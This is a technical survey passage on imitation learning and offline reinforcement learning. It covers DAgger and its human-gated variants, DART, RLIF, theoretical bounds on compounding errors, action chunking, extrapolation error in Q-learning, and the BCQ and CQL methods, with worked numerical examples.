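Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on a real car, which had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. Each method began with the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and then collected up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. The clone left the road six times and hit one obstacle, DAgger left the road once and hit one obstacle, and human-gated DAgger made neither error. The test used only five layouts of obstacles, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further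 testing.

Kelly and colleagues also used an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task, and recorded how much its members disagreed whenever the expert took over. They used these values to set a threshold for uncertainty. In simulation, policies that started from states above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. The approach depends on an expert who can notice danger and react in time, and they say it is unsuitable where people can't.

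Laskey and colleagues do not run the learner during data collection. Their method, DART, adds random noise to the expert's commands, so the robot keeps making small errors and the expert keeps correcting them. The robot executes the noisy command, but the label is the command the expert intended, so the robot does not learn to swerve, which Pomerleau feared ALVINN would do.

The noise has to resemble the learner's mistakes. DART estimates these by comparing an early policy with the expert on demonstrations the policy has not trained on, then scales the noise to match the error the researchers expect from the final policy. On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART did as well as DAgger, and on the humanoid the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during training. Noise of equal size in every direction performed poorly.

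In a test with four human demonstrators, a Toyota robot had to push objects aside to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. It succeeded in 79% of trials with DART and in 49% after ordinary behavior cloning. When DART added twice as much noise to the demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 72%, possibly because the demonstrators found the noise harder to handle.

All of these methods copy the expert's corrections, which may be poor. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake late, when it would be better to avoid the situation. RLIF instead learns from when the expert takes over. It assigns a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to avoid takeovers.

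The difference was largest with weak experts. One test used a simulated two-legged walker and an expert that scored about 20 on a scale where a strong reference policy scores 100. RLIF reached 103, while DAgger and human-gated DAgger both reached about 12. RLIF scored 19 when the takeovers came at random, so the method needs someone who can recognise a bad situation, even if that person can't handle it well. On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in every test trial after six rounds, or about 20 minutes.

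### Takeover data on robots in 2026

Robot researchers now often use the name DAgger for collecting human takeovers. In *Recova (2026)*, such data raised a robot's average success from 23.8% to 77.5% over several manipulation tasks. When the robot was learning to draw a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Small amounts of data can help. *FlowDAgger (2026)* reports that success in packing a toolbox rose from 13% to 80% after ten correction episodes. *EgoSteer (2026)* reports that average success rose from 22.5% to 62.5% after 8.3 hours of DAgger training.

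Comparing a policy before and after extra training does not show how much of the gain came from the choice of states and how much from having more data. *DexHiL (2026)* includes a baseline trained on offline data, with mixed results. In pulling out tissues, a DAgger variant succeeded in 80% of trials and the offline baseline in 75%. In grasping a plush toy, the DAgger variant succeeded in 20% and the offline baseline in 35%, a difference of three successes with 20 trials per method. A method that treated the human corrections separately from the rest of the data reached 95% on the tissues and 65% on the toy.

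The weight given to corrections seems to matter a good deal. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation (2026)*, a robot learned to fold a cardboard box from takeover data collected in rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours. Training on the takeovers alone, as in human-gated DAgger, made the policy worse. The researchers had recorded the original demonstrations inside a cage and the takeovers outside it, and the policy learned this difference. Training on whole episodes with extra weight on the takeovers worked better than training on whole episodes without the extra weight or on takeovers alone.

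In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found a kind of failure that corrections did not remove. In a simulated furniture task, the robot had to pick up a table leg, insert it and screw it in. Some of its training data came from a scripted expert that, like a person, sometimes paused or realigned the leg a hidden number of times. The policy saw only the last two camera frames, so it could not tell how long it had paused or how often it had realigned the leg.

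Three rounds of human-gated DAgger, with 40 corrections each, mostly fixed missed insertions and faulty screwing. The robot still idled or repeatedly realigned the leg, because both the right action and the corrections depended on events that the policy could not see. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies with a longer memory of 12 to 20 frames succeeded in up to 93.2% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the best policy that saw only two frames.

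## Do copying errors have to compound? Tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game

The T²ε bound takes the clone's error rate ε as given. It doesn't determine how many demonstrations a clone needs to reach that rate, or whether a learner that can ask the expert what to do needs fewer. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies both questions for tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, in which the right action may also depend on the time step.

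### The worst case, with and without an expert to ask

They compared three learners. The first receives n recorded episodes of the expert. The second receives the same recordings and is also told exactly where each action leads. The third has no recordings, but it plays n episodes itself and can get the expert's action in every state it reaches, as in DAgger.

Cloning from the recordings falls short of the expert's expected total reward by at most about |S|T²/n, ignoring constant factors. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, a learner that can query the expert does no better. In states it hasn't visited after n episodes, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where its own actions lead, so it has to guess. In the task they constructed, a wrong guess reduces its reward for the rest of the episode. This is consistent with DAgger's bound, which is better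 only when the recoverability u is small, because in a task like this u is about as large as T.

Knowing where actions lead does help, because in states without a demonstration the learner can choose the actions that bring its state distribution closest to the expert's. The learner's shortfall is at most about |S|T^1.5/n, which is a tenth of cloning's bound when T = 100.

They also re-examined the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that the T²ε bound cannot be improved. A clone solves that example perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows how badly a policy with error rate ε can perform, but not whether training on demonstrations would produce such a policy.

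### Counting faulty episodes instead of faulty steps

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) worked out how large the shortfall is after accounting for the training. In their simplest case, the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the set Π of candidate policies includes the expert's own. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R.

Take a candidate that would disagree with the expert at least once in a share q of episodes. The chance that it matches the expert throughout n demonstrations is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any candidate as bad as this survives is at most |Π|e^(−qn). So, except with a small probability δ, every candidate that matches all the demonstrations has

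q ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n

If the clone never disagrees with the expert during an episode, it earns the same reward. Otherwise it loses at most R. Its expected shortfall, which Foster and colleagues call regret, is therefore at most R·log(|Π|/δ)/n. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and this bound grows in proportion to T, whereas the older analysis gives T².

Suppose there are a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, and δ is 5%. Then at most 1.7% of episodes contain a disagreement, and the clone loses at most 1.7 of a possible 100. In the older analysis, the same data give an average error per step, ε, of at most 1.7%, but the bound on the loss is T²ε, or 168, which is more than the 100 the clone could possibly lose.

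The older analysis goes wrong because it uses only the average error rate and ignores how mistakes are distributed across episodes. An ε of 1.7% requires the clone to err at every step of the faulty episodes, while a cost of T²ε requires each faulty episode to contain only one mistake, so both cannot be true of the same clone. With one mistake per faulty episode, ε is 0.017% and T²ε is 1.7, which agrees with the new bound.

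### Why the loss and the shared weights matter

A clone rarely matches every recorded action, and an expert may act at random. To cover these cases, Foster and colleagues train with the logarithmic loss, which sums log(1/π(a | s)) over the recorded actions. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the sum for one episode measures how probable the clone makes the expert's entire sequence of actions. The fraction of wrong actions does not measure this. Language models train with the same loss.

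The proof uses the squared Hellinger distance D² between the distributions of the clone's episodes and the expert's, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. Training with the logarithmic loss keeps D² to at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. If the expert is deterministic, the shortfall is at most 4R·D².

Counting wrong actions gives the same guarantee as the logarithmic loss if the clone makes no mistakes. If training leaves an error of ε, Foster and colleagues find that the clone can lose up to R·T·ε in reward with counting and of order R·ε with the logarithmic loss. The advantage of the logarithmic loss is smaller than these bounds suggest, because they average the counted mistakes over steps but sum the logarithmic loss over the episode.

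The size of Π also matters. If one network chooses the actions at every step, log|Π| need not grow with the horizon, but it grows in proportion to T if each step has a separate policy. With ten states and two actions, for example, there are 1,024 policies that ignore the time step, so log|Π| is 6.9. With a separate policy at each of 100 steps, it is 693. The shortfall then grows with the horizon as follows.

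| | One policy shared by all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | no growth | T |
| Reward up to 1 at every step | T | T² |

Rajaraman and colleagues allowed a separate rule for each step, so their T² is the entry at the bottom right. The two results agree.

Nearly all practical imitation learning shares weights across steps, and Foster and colleagues found that in this setting querying the expert helps little in the worst case. They constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which every learner falls short by at least a constant times T/n. This holds even if u = 1 and the learner knows the task's dynamics and can query the expert. When each step has its own policy, however, a version of DAgger replaces the R in cloning's bound with u, which can be a large improvement.

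Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule and the second is a simple correction. A clone has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it resembles many real tasks in which recovering is easier than copying.

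The linear growth also depends on the expert being deterministic. If the expert randomises, the shortfall can be of order T·√(log|Π|/n), so the number of demonstrations needed to keep it fixed is proportional to T². In general, querying the expert cannot improve this either. The number of demonstrations needed is again proportional to T if no single action, good or bad, changes the expected reward by much.

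### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks they could lengthen without making them harder. Walker2d is a simulated two-legged figure that earns reward for moving to the right and staying alive. Its policy receives 17 numbers and outputs six continuous commands for the joints. BeamRider is an Atari shooting game whose policy takes the screen image as input and chooses among nine actions.

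The experts were neural networks trained with PPO. Each outputs a probability distribution over actions, so the researchers made the experts deterministic by always playing the mean action in Walker2d and the most probable one in BeamRider. The clone had the expert's architecture but started from random weights. The researchers trained it with the logarithmic loss on n expert episodes and used held-out expert episodes to decide when to stop. They repeated this for horizons from 50 to 500 steps and various values of n.

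Foster and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged 1 at every horizon. On this scale, the new bound predicts the same shortfall at every horizon, whereas the old one allows a tenfold rise between 50 and 500 steps. In Walker2d, the shortfall for a given number of demonstrations was largely independent of the horizon. In BeamRider, it was slightly smaller at longer horizons. They suspect this is because longer episodes contain more data, since a 500-step episode holds ten times as many recorded actions as a 50-step one.

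Mistakes therefore did not compound noticeably in these two tasks. Both tasks were favourable, however, because the clone had the same architecture as the expert and could in principle reproduce it, which is seldom true when a network copies a person.

In the text experiment, by contrast, the shortfall rose with T when the number of demonstrations was fixed. The learner had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. Each string needed exactly T more symbols, and a valid completion earned 1. The expert and the clone were small transformers of the same design, the kind of network behind language models.

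Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires a more complex policy as the strings get longer, so log|Π| grows even though all steps share weights. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert's weight matrices and took the logarithm. This measure rose with T. In a simple driving game, where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, it rose much less and the shortfall increased only slightly. The explanation fits both tasks, though the measure is only a proxy for what the theorem calls for.

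They also trained Walker2d clones with mean squared error, the loss used in the earliest behavioural cloning. These clones did about as well, but their held-out error predicted performance less well. During one training run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps, versions of the clone with nearly the same held-out squared error earned quite different rewards. The held-out logarithmic loss followed the reward closely.

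### Two systems that no smooth copy can steady

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that results of this kind do not carry over to robots, because a robot's commands are real numbers, which a learner will almost never reproduce exactly. Suppose the expert's command is a gently varying function of a position between 0 and 1. From n samples, a learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but its chance of matching the exact value is still zero. Every episode then counts as faulty by the measure above, so q = 1 and the bound is useless. The outcome depends instead on whether tiny differences grow or shrink.

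Copying errors can compound even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially and one would expect the errors to shrink. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks that are stable both without control and under the expert's control, with a smooth, deterministic expert. They proved that a smooth, memoryless clone can still have an error in use of at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for T = 100 and about 17,000 for T = 200.

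The construction uses two systems that look the same in the data. With one convenient choice of its parameter, the state is a pair of numbers (x, y), the commands are u and v, and the systems are

A: x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + u,  y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + v

B: x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + u,  y′ = 0.2y + v

where x′ and y′ are the values at the next step. The expert for A plays u = −1.4x − 0.6y and v = 0.6x. The expert for B plays u = 0.9x − 0.6y and v = 0. Either way, x′ = 0 and y′ = 0.2y, so the state settles quickly.

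The demonstrations near the origin all start with x = 0, and the expert keeps x at 0. In both systems, the recordings then show u = −0.6y and v = 0, with the same results. A clone that copies this must use u = ax − 0.6y, but the data don't determine a. Each step then multiplies x by 1.4 + a in system A and by a − 0.9 in system B. Errors shrink in A only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes errors grow by 15% a step in either system, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

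Doing nothing would have been safe, because both systems settle by themselves. In system A, x and y keep each other from growing. The command −0.6y cancels the influence of y on x and so removes this restraint. The expert is still safe because its other term, −1.4x, replaces the restraint, but the clone copies only the −0.6y term, the part of the expert's behaviour that appears in the data.

This matters only if the clone first makes some error in x. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the episodes in a separate region, where the right command is a curved function of the state that the learner can only estimate. The expert's command takes the state to the origin, but the clone's leaves it slightly off in the x direction, and the error grows from there.

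The theorem depends on the form of the policy, not on how the learner uses the recordings, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning. It does not apply to policies with memory, abrupt changes or randomness that depends on the state. These features can help. For example, if a system follows x′ = ±ρx + u and the learner does not know the sign, a policy that alternates between u = −ρx and u = ρx cancels x exactly on one of its first two moves. In simulations of the hard system, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, and its control error rose during training while its held-out loss fell. A diffusion policy, which generates commands by removing noise from random numbers, did better, and executing four or eight commands at a time did better still. Random commands outperformed every learned policy because they did not disrupt the system's own stability.

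If the system is unstable without control, no form of policy is guaranteed to avoid compounding errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can then double at every step if the state has enough dimensions.

### Where the two accounts differ

The two theorems do not conflict, because they rest on different assumptions.

| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Ones the clone can match exactly | Continuous |
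| Training error | Chance of any mismatch in an episode | Average distance between commands |
| Clone | From a limited set that includes the expert | Smooth, memoryless, with no state-dependent noise |
| Environment | Any | Stable, but unknown to the learner |
| Growth with the horizon | T, for a deterministic expert and shared weights | Exponential, up to a ceiling |

Walker2d has continuous commands, yet Foster and colleagues use it to illustrate their theorem. It satisfies two of their conditions by design, because the clone has the expert's architecture, so Π contains the expert's network, and one network serves all the steps. Exact matching is more doubtful, because the recorded expert always plays a single command while the clone spreads its probability over a range of commands. The squared Hellinger distance between a single point and a continuous spread is 2, its largest value, so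 the bound 4R·D² exceeds any possible loss. One could make Π finite by counting the settings of 32-bit weights, but a network with a few thousand weights would then have a log|Π| of at least tens of thousands, far more than the 500 demonstrations in the run described above.

So the theorem probably does not explain the flat curves for Walker2d. A result of Simchowitz and colleagues suggests another explanation. If the system stays stable with the clone in control, and the clone's commands change gradually with the state, its error in use is at most a constant multiple of its training error at every horizon. A clone that has learned a steady gait may meet these conditions, though neither group of researchers tested this. BeamRider's actions are discrete, so the original argument applies more directly.

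### Executing several actions before looking again

Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions and execute several of them before taking in a new image. A common explanation for why this helps is that the policy makes fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. The success of longer sequences on the hard system above seems to support this explanation. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested it on robot manipulation, using diffusion policies that predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them.

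With human demonstrations, executing an intermediate number of actions before looking again worked best in all four simulated tasks. The researchers then replaced the people with automated experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, and success in every task was highest when the robot looked again after every action. When they put pauses and hidden counts back into the scripted expert's behaviour for the furniture task, longer action sequences worked better again. Committing to several actions helps a policy get through a pause whose length it cannot see.

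They also varied the amount of data in the furniture task. With 100 demonstrations, executing four actions at a time was best even when the policy could see everything the expert knew, as compounding would predict. Increasing the data from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations changed the best number of actions only slightly, and corrections collected with human-gated DAgger also had little effect on it. Compounding thus mattered when data were scarce, but with more data, information that only the expert had mattered more.

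Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues found longer sequences useful even with a deterministic expert whose behaviour depended only on visible information. Zeng and colleagues suggest this may be because the training set was small, or because the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time and the recordings kept only its successes, which distorted the data. The disagreement is unsettled because Zeng and colleagues tested their remedies for compounding on only one task. Their experiments also do not test the theorem on exponential growth, which is proved for a class of simple policies that excludes their diffusion policies.

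More memory changed the result in the same direction on real robots. The tasks included shaking a single pill out of a bottle and slipping a piece of paper into a tight bag. With two frames of memory, the policy did best when it executed eight actions at a time. With eight frames, it did best executing two at a time, and success was higher overall. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials.

### Reweighting the recordings

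If nobody can collect more data, one can still change how much each recorded example counts. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, deal with recordings in which the expert's actions are right but the states appear in the wrong proportions. This happens, for example, if a camera in one room records more often than a camera in another. Their method, DrilDICE, trains the clone against the most damaging plausible distribution of states d:

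min_π max_d E₍s∼d₎ [ C_π(s) ] − α · D(d ‖ d_D)

Here C_π(s) is the clone's disagreement with the expert in state s, and d_D is the distribution in the recordings. The term D grows as d moves away from d_D, and α sets how strongly D counts. The distribution d must also be one that some policy could produce, which means the visits to each state must match the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from other states. Without this limit, the worst distribution would put all its weight on the state where the clone does worst.

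Training alternates between computing a weight for every recorded example and fitting the clone to the weighted examples. Seo and colleagues report that DrilDICE outperformed existing offline methods on datasets with distorted proportions, including a small grid of four rooms in which they changed how often each room appeared. But if the recordings contain no view from the verge, or no state with x different from 0, weighting can't supply one. The method corrects bias in how people collected the expert's data, not the drift that the clone causes by acting.

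### When recorded demonstrations are enough

The policy has to be able to represent the expert's rule, and its inputs have to include whatever the expert reacts to. The kart and Mario learners in the DAgger experiments were linear formulas, and Mario's expert could read the game's internal state, so neither task is likely to have met both conditions. This may be why cloning did so badly there but so well when networks copied networks of the same design.

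With discrete actions, a deterministic expert and a single policy for all time steps, ordinary cloning is then enough in principle. The shortfall grows no faster than T, provided longer tasks don't need more complex policies, and it shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Questioning the expert may still save effort in a particular task, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

Continuous actions require more of the data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's control damps disturbances and the recorded states are spread smoothly over a region around the expert's path. Once the training error is small enough, the error in use then grows at most in proportion to the horizon T. In the example with systems A and B, a few recordings that began with x slightly different from 0 would have shown the missing part of the expert's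 rule. Adding random noise to the expert's commands, as in DART, can produce such a spread, and Pomerleau achieved something similar by computing shifted images.

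## Offline Q-learning and the actions missing from its data

A policy that clones a mediocre driver will be mediocre at best. The goal of offline reinforcement learning is to do better than the driver by using logged rewards, which show which of the driver's actions turned out well. Most offline methods build on Q-learning, which in principle can learn from data collected by any policy, but the standard versions often fail on a fixed log. They fail because of a mismatch that the learner itself creates during training, before it takes any action.

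### How Q-learning works

Q-learning estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size. Once the estimates are right, the best policy is to take the action with the highest value in each state.

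The algorithm learns from transitions. Each one records a state s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. For each transition it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

where η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. The expression in square brackets is the target. It adds the reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and that value is itself one of the learner's estimates. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

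Suppose a corridor has three rooms, and the only reward is 1 for stepping from room 3 to the exit. The estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and η is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with its target. An update for room 3 sets the value of stepping forward to 1. An update for room 2 then gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and one for room 1 gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The reward affects the estimate one room further back with each update, so the data doesn't need to include a single walk through the whole corridor.

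Q-learning can therefore join parts of different trips, which researchers call stitching. If one driver in the log went from A to B and another from B to C, Q-learning can find a route from A to C that neither drove. A clone would only reproduce the mix of what the two drivers did at B.

Q-learning is an off-policy method because its target does not depend on which policy chose the action a. It converges to the right values whichever policy collected the data, as long as every possible transition keeps appearing, but logged data seldom meets that condition.

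When there are many states, a neural network replaces the table of values, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and the target. A second copy of the network, updated slowly, supplies the values inside the target, which keeps the target steady. If actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the program can't compare them all. Actor-critic methods such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) therefore train another network, the actor, to output the action with the highest value according to the value network (the critic).

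### Values that the log cannot supply

Each logged transition contains an action a, but the maximum in the Q-learning target is over every action a′ in the next state, including actions that were never taken there. For those actions, a table would return its initial value, while a network estimates a value from other states and actions.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the states in these targets all come from the log, so only the actions can be unfamiliar during training. Unfamiliar states appear later, when the finished policy takes control, as with ALVINN. Unfamiliar actions are a problem during training because updating the learner's estimates can change which action it looks up next, even though the dataset stays the same.

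Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. They define it as the error in value learning that comes from a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions the current policy would really visit. They gave three causes:

- Absent data. If the log has no record of an action in a state, and few records of anything similar, the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong.
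- Model bias. Where chance plays a part, the log may misstate the odds. If an action causes a crash 10% of the time and the log records it five times, there is a 59% chance that the log shows no crash at all.
- Training mismatch. The network fits common records more closely than rare ones, so it may be inaccurate for the actions the new policy prefers. Giving rare records more weight helps only if the log contains some.

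For a finite set of states and actions, extrapolation error has an exact form. Let Q^π be the true value of policy π, and let Q_B be the value one would calculate by treating the frequencies in the log as the real probabilities. The error is ε(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Q_B(s, a), which is negative when the estimate is too high. It satisfies

ε(s, a) = Σ_s′ [ P(s′ | s, a) − P_B(s′ | s, a) ] · [ r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q_B(s′, a′) ] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) ε(s′, a′)

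where P gives the true probabilities of the next state and P_B the frequencies in the log. Everything before the plus sign that stands outside the brackets is the error that arises at this step. The rest is the error inherited from the next step, multiplied by γ. If the policy would take an action in s′ whose estimate is 10 too high, the action that leads to s′ becomes 9.9 too high at γ = 0.99, and the one before it 9.8.

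Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Frictional Q-Learning* that for methods that keep the policy near the data, the theoretical bound on this error grows with 1/(1 − γ)². That factor is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

In a deterministic environment, a single record of a transition is enough to know it exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that extrapolation error is then zero for any reward function if and only if the log contains every state-action pair the policy visits.

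A learner that generalises can choose badly even when its log contains only optimal behaviour. In an example adapted from theirs, pressing a button in room 1 earns 1 and leads to room 2. In room 2, pressing a button earns nothing, and walking back leads to room 1. The log contains one press in room 1 and one walk back from room 2, both optimal. A method that estimates an action's value from the nearest records of the same action has only one record of each, so it gives each action the same value in both rooms. At γ = 0.99, those values are about 50.3 for pressing and 49.7 for walking back, so in room 2 the method presses the button instead of walking back.

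### Two agents with the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG on simulated robots, including Hopper, a one-legged figure that has to hop forward. In each test, a newly initialised agent learned from data that another policy had collected, without interacting with the environment itself. They ran each test with five random seeds and measured performance every 5,000 steps over ten episodes.

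| Setting | Data | Result for the DDPG agent without control |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million transitions from another agent's training, with large random noise, N(0, 0.5), added to its actions | Unstable value estimates, much worse than the collecting agent |
| Concurrent | Another agent's transitions over 1 million steps, with noise N(0, 0.1), while both agents learn from them | Worse than the collecting agent in every trial |
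| Imitation | 1 million transitions from a trained expert | Estimates diverge and the agent fails to learn |
| Imperfect demonstrations | 100,000 transitions from an expert that acts at random 30% of the time and adds noise N(0, 0.3) otherwise | Poor performance |

The concurrent setting is the most informative. Both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same transitions at the same time, but they began with different random weights and only one chose the actions. Its value estimates stayed stable, while the other agent's diverged. Too little data or poor data can't explain the gap, because the agent that chose the actions learned well from the same transitions. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the difference between the two initial policies was enough to cause a damaging extrapolation error.

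When the collecting agent overrates an action, it tries the action, and the disappointing result enters the data, so the agent can correct its estimate. Researchers call this process corrective feedback. If the other agent, which only learns from that data, overrates a different action, neither agent tries it, so the mistake remains.

Off-policy learning sometimes succeeds. Fujimoto and colleagues also collected 5,000 steps of purely random movement for each of two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm. DDPG learned both tasks from these logs because random movement covers such small problems well.

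Kumar and colleagues report a similar comparison on expert logs from three simulated robots, using a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another off-policy method, scored −1.9, 0.7 and −0.3. Cloning the same logs, without using the rewards, scored 107.0, 109.0 and 125.7.

### Ten unseen actions

Extrapolation errors can make value estimates too high or too low, but the maximum in the Q-learning target selects the ones that are too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that errors from any source can bias the target upwards, even if the estimates are right on average.

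Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and none of them appear in the log. If the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54. With a discount of 0.99, the target is then too high by 0.99 × 1.54, or about 1.52, on average.

Now suppose that every state is like this, and that the network's errors come on top of whatever bias the estimates already have. If b is the current bias, a backup (one round of updates) changes it to 0.99 × (b + 1.54). Starting from 0, the bias is about 15 after ten backups and 97 after a hundred. It settles where a backup no longer changes it, at

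0.99 × 1.54 / 0.01 ≈ 152

The final bias depends on the number of actions and on the discount:

| Unseen actions | Average of the highest error | Final bias at γ = 0.9 | Final bias at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 | 56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 14 | 152 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 23 | 248 |

This model is simplified, since a real network's errors are not independent across actions and a real log has at least one action for each state. Adding a logged action that is also worth 0 would barely change the bias, because the chance that all ten errors are negative is 1 in 1,024. Adding a logged action worth 5 would at first keep the bias close to zero, because errors of that size are very rare.

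Errors in real estimates can also be much larger than those in the model, where they always have the same size. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests on a Hopper log, the estimated value of the policy exceeded its true value by 26 trillion, even though the method took the lower of two networks' estimates, a common precaution against overestimation. With twenty networks, the excess was still 885,000.

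Another precaution is double Q-learning, in which one set of estimates picks the best action and a separate set supplies its value. An error that makes an action look good in one set is then less likely to appear in the other. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the usual version for neural networks only partly removes the overestimation bias. Offline, the method is also limited because both networks learn from the same log, which contains no evidence about the missing actions.

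### Staying near the logged actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy was batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions similar to those in the log:

1. Train a generative network on the log to produce, for a given state, actions like the ones the log contains there.
2. In each state, draw ten candidate actions from it.
3. Let another network adjust each candidate by at most a set amount Φ, in whichever direction raises its estimated value.
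4. Take the adjusted candidate with the highest estimated value, both when computing targets and when acting.

To compute the targets, BCQ uses two value networks and weights the lower estimate 75% and the higher one 25%. Networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar states, so this lowers the value of actions that lead to them.

With a single candidate and Φ = 0, BCQ is behavioural cloning. As Φ and the number of candidates grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. On expert data, a larger Φ made the value estimates less stable and the policy worse.

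BCQ was the only method that matched or outperformed the policy that collected the data in all four settings above. Cloning did slightly better than BCQ in the imitation setting, as expected with expert data. On the imperfect demonstrations, BCQ did much better than the noisy expert, so it could tell good logged actions from bad ones. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, with a table of values in a deterministic environment, this kind of learning finds the best policy that uses only logged actions. In any state from the log, that policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data.

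That guarantee also implies a limit, since a policy made of logged actions can only be as good as they allow. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2020) report in *Offline Learning for Planning* that BCQ can do worse than plain deep Q-learning on logs from a random policy. Such logs already contain most actions, so there is little extrapolation error to prevent, and BCQ's constraint leaves little room for improvement. The same can happen with BEAR, a later, less strict method that allows any action the policy that produced the logs might have taken, however rarely.

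### Lowering the value of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues, lets the policy choose freely but changes what the value network learns. It minimises

α · ( E₍s∼D, a∼μ₎ [ Q(s, a) ] − E₍(s, a)∼D₎ [ Q(s, a) ] ) + ½ · E₍D₎ [ ( Q(s, a) − target )² ]

where D is the log. The squared term is ordinary Q-learning. The term with μ lowers the values of actions drawn from a distribution μ, which favours actions with high current estimates. The term with the minus sign raises the values of logged actions, so that the penalty does not lower everything. The weight α sets how strong the correction is.

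In the most common version, the average over μ becomes log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation to the maximum. Suppose that in some state the only logged action has an estimated value of 5 and an unseen action has 9. The penalty then pushes the unseen value down and the logged value up, each with strength 0.98α. Once the unseen value has fallen to 1, the strength is only 0.02α. The squared term holds the logged value near its target, but no logged data pulls the unseen value back up.

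If α is large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy is no higher than its true value, and the minimum α shrinks as the log grows. Kumar and colleagues prove this for tabular models, linear models and some neural networks, but not for deep networks in general. On three Hopper logs, CQL's estimates were 7 to 43 points below the true values.

They also show that CQL in effect maximises the reward calculated from the log, minus a penalty for departing from the policy that collected it. In a single state, the penalty is α times

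Σₐ π(a | s) · ( π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1 )

where π_β is the collecting policy. The sum is 0 if the new policy copies the old one. If the new policy always takes an action that the log contains 10% of the time, the sum is 9, and for an action that the log contains 1% of the time, it is 99.

In the fork example, policy A took the right branch, which gives a reward of 2 instead of 1, on only 10% of its trips. With the penalty, the best policy goes right with probability 0.1 + 0.045/α, capped at 1. It always goes right at α = 0.05, but does so 55% of the time at α = 0.1 and only 14.5% at α = 1. A strong penalty thus keeps the learned policy close to the logged behavior even when the data are good evidence for departing from it.

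The scores for Walker2d show both the benefit and the limit:

| Source of the log | Cloning | SAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 125.7 | −0.3 | 153.9 |
| Policy of medium skill | 6.6 | 0.9 | 79.2 |
| Random and expert policies combined | 0.7 | 0.8 | 91.1 |
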